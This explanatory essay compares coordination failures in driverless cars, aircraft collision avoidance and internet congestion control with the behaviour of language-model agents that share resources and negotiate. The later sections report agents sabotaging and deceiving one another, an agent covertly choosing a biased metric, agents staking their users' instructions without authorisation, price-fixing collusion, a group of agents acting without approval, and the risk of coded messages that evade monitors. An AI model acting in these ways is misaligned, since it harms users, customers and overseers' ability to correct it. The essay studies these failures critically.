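Driverless cars in San Francisco faced a failure of central control on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

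Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). But with so many signals out at once, the cars sent more requests for confirmation than the company could handle, Smart Cities Dive reports. Cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his apartment and that his driver had to swerve between them. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

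Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which could have cut cars off from the staff. Waymo's explanation focuses on the backlog of requests, so it is unclear how much lost contact contributed. The company's count of successful crossings doesn't give a failure rate, because there is no matching count of cars that got stuck.

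Waymo responded by updating the whole fleet's software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also acknowledged that some of its procedures dated from its early deployment, according to IoT Insider. The cars could follow the four-way-stop rule without central help, but they needed help when they were uncertain, and they were all uncertain on the same evening. Stopping is usually the safest choice for one uncertain car, but when dozens stop, they block a street that ambulances may need.

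### Robots that each take half the swerve

Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes both step to one side and then both step back. Robots can get stuck repeating the same moves. If each robot assumes that the other will keep going straight, each swerves far enough to avoid the collision on its own. Their old paths then look clear, so both turn back and are on a collision course again.

*Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (Jur van den Berg, Ming Lin and Dinesh Manocha, 2008) proposed *reciprocal collision avoidance*, a way for two robots to avoid colliding without exchanging messages. Each robot observes the other's position and velocity and works out the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision. It makes half of that change and assumes the other robot will make the other half.

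Suppose two robots, each a metre wide, are 10 metres apart and heading straight for each other at 1 metre a second. They will meet in five seconds, and by then their centres must be a metre apart sideways. Each therefore moves aside at about 0.1 metres a second, in opposite directions, and they just miss. If only one moves aside at that speed, their centres are half a metre apart and they collide.

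In practice, the robot recalculates many times a second and makes up half of the remaining shortfall each time, so with enough room it may still get past. At high speed or in a crowd, it may run out of time, and it may have even less time if the other robot swerves into its path. A robot can take the whole swerve when it meets something that won't cooperate, such as a wall, but it has to identify the obstacle correctly. If two robots each mistake the other for a wall, they go back to dodging the same way repeatedly, like two people meeting in a corridor.

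Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha later worked with Stephen Guy to test a version of the method that handles many robots at once. It found collision-free moves for thousands of simulated robots in a few milliseconds when all of them followed the same method.

### Two authorities in one cockpit

Airliners use a similar idea, but their computers coordinate the direction of the swerve instead of choosing it at random. The Traffic Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a computer on each aircraft that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will be closest. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, above 20,000 feet the system warns the crew when the closest approach is less than 48 seconds away and issues an order at 35 seconds. The computers on the two aircraft coordinate their orders so that one crew climbs and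 the other descends. If both computers pick the same direction, the one with the higher identification number switches.

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed its onboard collision-avoidance system and the other followed a human controller. All 71 people on board died.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
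| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent while the controller is busy at another screen |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

The controller was working alone at two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't get through.

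The Tupolev's copilot pointed out twice that TCAS was ordering a climb. But the Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, while the Boeing's manual put TCAS first. Both crews did what their training required. The controller and TCAS were both working, but the crews had no common rule about which to obey. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

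The same conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in 2001, when a controller confused two flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft to descend. From November 2003, strengthened international rules required crews to follow TCAS and never to manoeuvre against it. Engineers also changed the software to reverse its instructions in more situations, which helps when one crew does the opposite of what the software predicted.

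A clear rule didn't remove the problem entirely. Over Switzerland in 2011, an experienced crew broke company procedures by following a controller's clearance to descend while their collision-avoidance system (TCAS) was ordering a climb. Their aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another, according to SKYbrary's *A319 / PRM1, en-route, near Fribourg Switzerland, 2011*. The investigators found no explanation for the crew's decision.

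### Slowing down voluntarily on the internet

Drivers and pilots rarely gain from a crash, but a computer can gain by sending more than its share of data. Computers send data in small packets, which a router queues when a link is busy and drops when the queue is full. In October 1986, senders that kept resending delayed packets severely congested the early internet. The data rate between two sites in Berkeley about 400 yards apart fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40, as Van Jacobson and Michael Karels describe in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988).

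Their solution left the decisions to the senders. Each sender limits how much data it has in transit, raises the limit by one packet per round trip as long as no packets are lost, and halves it when one is. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain showed in 1989 why such a rule moves senders towards equal shares. Suppose two senders use a link that can carry 100 units.

| | Sender A | Sender B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
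| Link is full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Link is full again | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Link is full again | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |

Halving the limits takes more from the sender with the larger limit, while the increases are equal. No sender needs information about how many others there are or how much they are trying to send. But the increases are equal only if round trips take equally long. A sender close to its destination has a shorter round trip, so it raises its limit more often and gets a larger share.

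Nothing forces a sender to slow down, and one that follows a different rule can take far more than an equal share of a link. Google's BBR estimates the link's capacity instead of backing off at each lost packet. *Modeling BBR's Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (Ware et al., 2019) examines measurements in which one BBR connection took about 40% of a link that it shared with as many as 16 ordinary ones. With 16, an equal share would have been about 6%. BBR's designers weren't trying to cheat anyone, but they had changed the rule for only some users.

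*Fair queueing* protects the ordinary senders. In the 1980s, John Nagle proposed that routers keep a separate queue for each sender and serve the queues in turn. That still favoured senders with large packets, so Alan Demers, Srinivasan Keshav and Scott Shenker refined it in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (1989). The router calculates when each packet would finish if it sent one bit from each queue in turn, then sends whole packets in that order. If it counts time in these turns, the formula is

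finish = max(arrival, finish of the sender's previous packet) + length.

A sender that floods the router mostly lengthens its own queue. The next table compares these separate queues with a single queue that drops packets in proportion to demand, on a link that can carry 90 units.

| Sender | Wants | Gets from a single queue | Gets with fair queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.75 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 11.25 | 30 |
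| C | 200 | 75 | 50 |

C still gets whatever capacity the others leave unused, so none is idle. The weakness is that a user who can pose as ten senders gets ten queues.

### What carries over to language-model agents

In all these systems, users have only a few ways to yield, and everyone understands them the same way. Users also rely on a signal that is quick to read and fairly hard to fake, such as an aircraft's altitude or a missing packet. The systems work less well for users who can't read the signal, such as blind pedestrians. The systems also need a rule for ties, and two of them use an identification number, similar to the ordering rule that stopped language models from deadlocking over forks.

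Users also have to follow compatible procedures and know which one takes priority. Robots that each make half the swerve needed to avoid a collision depended on this, as did the crews at Überlingen. Agents from different companies seem least likely to meet this condition. If agents in a cluster can message one another, obey a coordinator and follow a queueing rule, someone has to decide in advance which of the three takes priority when they conflict.

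The comparison with agents is weakest on how much users' needs differ. Crossing a junction a few seconds late matters about equally to most drivers, so an arbitrary order does little harm. Routers can forward data without anyone having to judge whose data matters or trust senders' claims of urgency. But the jobs on the overnight cluster differ greatly in value. Fair queueing would give much the same result as equal quotas, and tokens that Nadia's tests need would go to Omar's checks.

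Agents are also less predictable than the machines in these examples. A sender's software halves its limit every time, whereas GPT-6 Luna often didn't follow an explicit rule for choosing a server. An agent can reinterpret a rule, persuade another agent not to follow it or start extra copies of itself, none of which a car can do at a junction. Agents will also share resources that nobody has tested them on. Engineers spent years testing TCAS on one kind of encounter and still had to revise it after two aircraft collided.

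The methods that depend least on users' cooperation should therefore transfer best to AI agents. An operator can give each user a separate queue, or refuse access without a booking, whatever models the agents run on. It is also sensible for an agent to halve its demand when the cluster is busy, but the *BBR* measurements suggest it might get little in return if another user's agent follows a different rule.

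## Are negotiated agreements safe for users and outsiders?

An agent can bargain honestly, keep its word and still agree to something its user would have refused. It can also get its user an excellent deal at the expense of people who had no agent in the talks. Neither outcome gives the agents a reason to object, so these failures are harder to notice than a deadlock or a depleted resource.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

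As part of a study from August 2026, Anthropic had three agents translate one program into different languages. The agents couldn't all carry out their instructions, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic designed the experiment after seeing a similar problem in real use. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and became more aggressive as the conflict went on. Some disguised what they were doing.

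| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent ended the conflict by shutting the others out |
| Passivity | All but one of the agents gave up and stopped taking part |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict |
| Unsettled | The agents were still in conflict when time ran out |

Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Some of those truces came only after one agent had shut the others out and then reversed this, so the 98% figure doesn't measure the damage done before the truce.

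In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They left written explanations and apologies, removed the harmful code they had planted, and asked for a person to step in. This was probably the best result available to the users, because at most one of them could have the program in the language they wanted. A person could find out why each user had asked for a particular language before choosing one.

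### Winning by choosing the measure

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents decided among themselves who would control the codebase by holding a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each language. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and gave up on their users' instructions.

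The choice of measure can decide such a contest before it starts. Suppose the Rust version handles 9,000 requests a second, the Go version 7,000 and the TypeScript version 2,000. One of the company's programmers knows Rust, three know Go and eight know TypeScript. Rust wins on speed, but TypeScript wins on how many people can maintain the program. If the TypeScript user cared about maintenance but never mentioned it, that user's agent might accept a speed test as fair.

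A tournament is still far better than sabotage. The agents wrote this mediating rule themselves and the losers kept to it, which supporters of negotiation can count as a success. But nobody had authorised the agents to stake their users' instructions on a contest, and the losing users would have learned of it only after it was over.

### Collusion with and without a private channel

In a pricing game from the same study, the agents did well for the sellers they represented, but this would have been at buyers' expense. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each tried to maximise its own profit. The game was a form of Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices simultaneously and customers favour the cheapest.

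Suppose there are three sellers and 90 customers, who each buy one item from the cheapest seller if the price is no more than 16. Each item costs the sellers 10. If all three charge 16, each sells 30 items and makes a profit of 180. A seller that cuts its price to 15.99 gets all 90 customers and makes a profit of about 539, so the others have to cut their prices too, and the price falls towards 10.

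Repeated rounds can deter sellers from cutting the price. If the others respond to a cut by charging 10 from then on, the seller that made the cut earns 539 once and nothing afterwards, whereas three rounds at 16 would have earned it 540. As long as the high price holds, the customers together pay 540 more in each round than they would at cost.

When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to help divide up the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Groups with no direct way to communicate also colluded, matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

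The second result is more troubling for regulators. Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally forbids agreements to fix prices but usually allows a seller to decide independently to match a public price.

Anthropic partly blames the agents' collusion on their similarity, which also led them to flood a job queue with requests. But similarity doesn't always help agents collude. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

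### Pricing programs before language models

Economists studied collusion between pricing programs long before language models could run a shop. *Institutional AI* traces the research back to 1999, when Amy Greenwald and Jeffrey Kephart examined markets where programs search for prices and reset them automatically. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level. The programs learned, without communicating, to punish price cuts and then return to high prices.

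Stephanie Assad and colleagues reported in 2024 that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations adopted pricing software. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than simply setting better prices.

Unlike these older programs, language models don't need a long period of trial and error in each market. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Sara Fish and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiments on whether such models would collude without being told to, and their agents reached prices above the competitive level. In a 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, firms run by language models divided up several markets by specialising in different products, again without exchanging messages.

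Adding a third seller makes collusion harder, because each seller gets a smaller share of the high profits and gains more by undercutting. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this with nine models over 300 rounds. Each item cost 1 to supply. With two sellers, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the most profitable joint price was 1.92. With three, the competitive price fell to 1.37, but all three proprietary models, including GPT-5, still kept their prices above it.

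Differences between agents may also weaken collusion. In the example with 90 customers, a seller that expects to leave the market after two rounds makes 360 if it keeps the price at 16 and 539 if it undercuts immediately. Experiments with identical agents may therefore overstate the danger of collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion survives the differences typical of real markets.

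The coalitions in *SCARCE* disadvantaged only other agents, but agents that rent processors by auction could form similar coalitions and underpay the owner by taking turns to bid low.

### Why safe agents may form an unsafe group

A developer who tests each agent alone may miss these problems. One important safety property is *corrigibility*, which means that an agent accepts human oversight, including a decision to change it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group can fail to be corrigible even if each of its members would be corrigible alone.

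They built on a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which one agent can act, switch itself off or ask a person for approval. Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking a person who approves only good actions is worth 5 on average, because the person allows the action if it is worth 10 and blocks it if it is worth −6. The agent therefore prefers to ask. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, asking is worth less, and an agent that is confident enough will act on its own.

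Suppose agents A and B each run an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one manager. If both campaigns run, A's gets 40% of the budget and B's gets 60%. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is very unsure of both figures. The manager knows the true values and usually, but not always, chooses well. In each cell, the first number is the value A expects and the second is the value B expects.

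| | B launches | B asks |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **A asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If B scraps its campaign, A expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so A asks. The same is true for B if A scraps its campaign. By this definition, each agent is corrigible on its own.

When both campaigns are possible, A expects slightly more from launching (0.41) than from asking (0.39), even if B asks. If A launches, B expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking. So both launch, although each would expect more if both asked. Each agent launches to avoid the risk that the manager will run only the other's campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

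The margins are small because the example is close to a threshold. An agent this uncertain, with a manager this reliable, stops asking once it expects its action to add more than 0.5. But the problem isn't limited to this example. Agrawal and colleagues proved that individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group if the value of their actions together is the sum of the separate values. If the combined value differs even slightly from that sum, the group can fail to be corrigible. Suppose an agent expects 0.40 from its own action, and the two agents' actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the other agent acts, this agent expects its action to add 0.55, so it acts without asking. Agents that share a scarce resource will rarely meet the proof's condition, because one agent's use changes what the others can achieve.

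The model has one overseer, and its agents choose simultaneously without exchanging messages. Agents with different overseers may have even more reason to act first. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose agents both detect a cyber threat. If both agents wait for approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. A believable promise to wait could solve this problem, but in the advertising example A would still gain by launching.

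Real groups of agents have also recently coordinated without permission and affected outside organisations, according to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026). There is some evidence of a similar problem in business tasks. *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic found organisations of agents improved on business measures but fell behind on ethics across 12 simulated consulting and software tasks.

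Training agents to avoid one failure can cause another. Anderson argues that agents trained to work under other agents may defer too readily to a group, while those trained to compete may exploit or fight one another. In a simulated vending-machine business, Claude lied to others and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

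### Limits and signed mandates

The losing agents in the tournament could have protected their users better if they had not been allowed to give up the choice of language. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) recommends that users clearly define an agent's authority at the start, much as banks require explicit authorisation for particular transactions. On the overnight cluster, Omar could let his agent drop all forty checks, while Nadia could forbid hers to drop any test.

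However, tight limits can make agreement impossible. The budget of 100 million tokens covers all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's ten runs. But if Viktor's agent may drop only four runs, the two users' jobs need 104.4 million tokens, and no allocation respects both limits.

Users also have a reason to set tight limits. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can gain by limiting what they can concede, because the other side must then give way or lose the deal. If both sides do this, they may fail to reach a deal.

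Agents also need a way to check what another agent is allowed to promise. NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has considered digitally signed documents that confirm a user's instructions and goals and the rules the agent must follow. Clubic compares this to a mandate in French law, which since 1804 has barred representatives from exceeding their powers. Nadia's agent could check that Omar had authorised a concession before relying on it. If an agent exceeded its mandate, the user would have a record showing that it had.

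But a signed mandate doesn't establish whose instructions come first. All three agents in Anthropic's codebase experiment could have carried valid mandates and still fought over the program. A mandate can also reveal the most a buyer will pay. If a slot is worth 8 to one user and 5 to its current holder, and the mandate shows that the buyer's agent may pay up to 8, the seller can ask for nearly 8. A trusted service could avoid this by confirming that an offer is within the agent's authority without disclosing the limit.

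A signed agreement doesn't show that the agent understood its user. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Anthropic's researchers point out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood the person they represent. An outside test would be useful because users may not notice poor representation, as Project Deal showed. But a general certificate can't guarantee that an agent knows what a particular user wants at a given moment.

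### Asking a person

No limit or mandate can cover every conflict, so agents will sometimes need to refer a decision to a person. Anthropic is reportedly considering how often agents should do this during a negotiation. Frequent referrals would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

People's attention is already scarce at companies that use many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Answering only the important questions would take much less time, but those questions may arrive all at once, as they did when San Francisco's driverless taxis overwhelmed Waymo's staff during the power cut.

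An agent may also lose out by asking while others act. In the advertising example, A expected −0.18 if it asked while B launched, compared with −0.10 if it launched too. An operator could prevent this by freezing the disputed resource until somebody answers. But an agent could then hold up a rival by asking needless questions, and a machine could sit idle all night while the person who could answer slept.

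When two users' instructions conflict, the agents should refer the decision to someone with authority over both. Asking an agent's own user works for decisions that affect only that user, such as whether to accept a later slot. But it does little to protect outsiders, because a seller may gladly tell its agent to keep prices high when asked.

### Watching messages and prices

Auditing private channels would have exposed the minimum prices that Anthropic's agents agreed on. A cluster's operator could similarly log agents' messages and check them for bid rotation or deals to exclude other users. The log would also help users find out why their agents made a concession.

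Monitoring can also expose private messages that agents send for legitimate purposes. A user might tell one colleague's agent about a medical appointment but not want the operator to read about it. If collusion earns high rewards in training and a monitor penalises only what it can detect, agents may also learn to hide their collusion. Anderson warns that they could develop coded messages that evade monitoring altogether.

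Someone who read every message would still miss the groups that colluded through public prices. Reading the agents' reasoning isn't enough either, since Lee and Park found that a model could describe its reasoning accurately and still keep prices high.

An auditor could look at the results instead. Lee and Park measure collusion by how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the most that the sellers could make together:

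(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint maximum − competitive profit).

In the example with 90 customers, competition leaves the sellers with almost no profit, and each can make at most 180 by colluding. If all three charge 13, each makes 90, for a score of 0.5. This method doesn't depend on finding an agreement, but the auditor has to know the sellers' costs and what customers would pay, which are known in a simulation but hard to estimate in a real market. A high score can also have an innocent cause, such as a sudden shortage, so it is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of collusion.

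### Norms for agents that negotiate

Anthropic is also drafting what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, according to the Financial Times report summarized by NDTV Profit. It has asked law firms how lawyers represent their clients while respecting a fair outcome. It also wants agents to judge how far they can trust other agents without becoming too suspicious. The company declined to comment.

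Norms could help in situations that detailed rules don't cover. For example, agents might have avoided much of the sabotage over the codebase if they had first assumed that their instructions might conflict. But Anthropic notes that agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. A lawyer who breaks professional rules, by contrast, can lose the right to practise. If only one company's agents follow the norms, other companies' agents may take advantage of them. Users might then switch to a more aggressive agent, even if the gain from aggression is small.

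Who writes the norms also matters. Clubic reports that France's competition authority called in July for open standards in commerce between agents, so that no dominant company could set the rules alone. Several companies had told the authority that they feared collusion if agents negotiated prices with one another. Norms based on how lawyers treat the other side would not address that fear, because two sellers' agents could be honest and fair to each other while agreeing to overcharge every customer. The norms would also have to protect people outside the negotiation.
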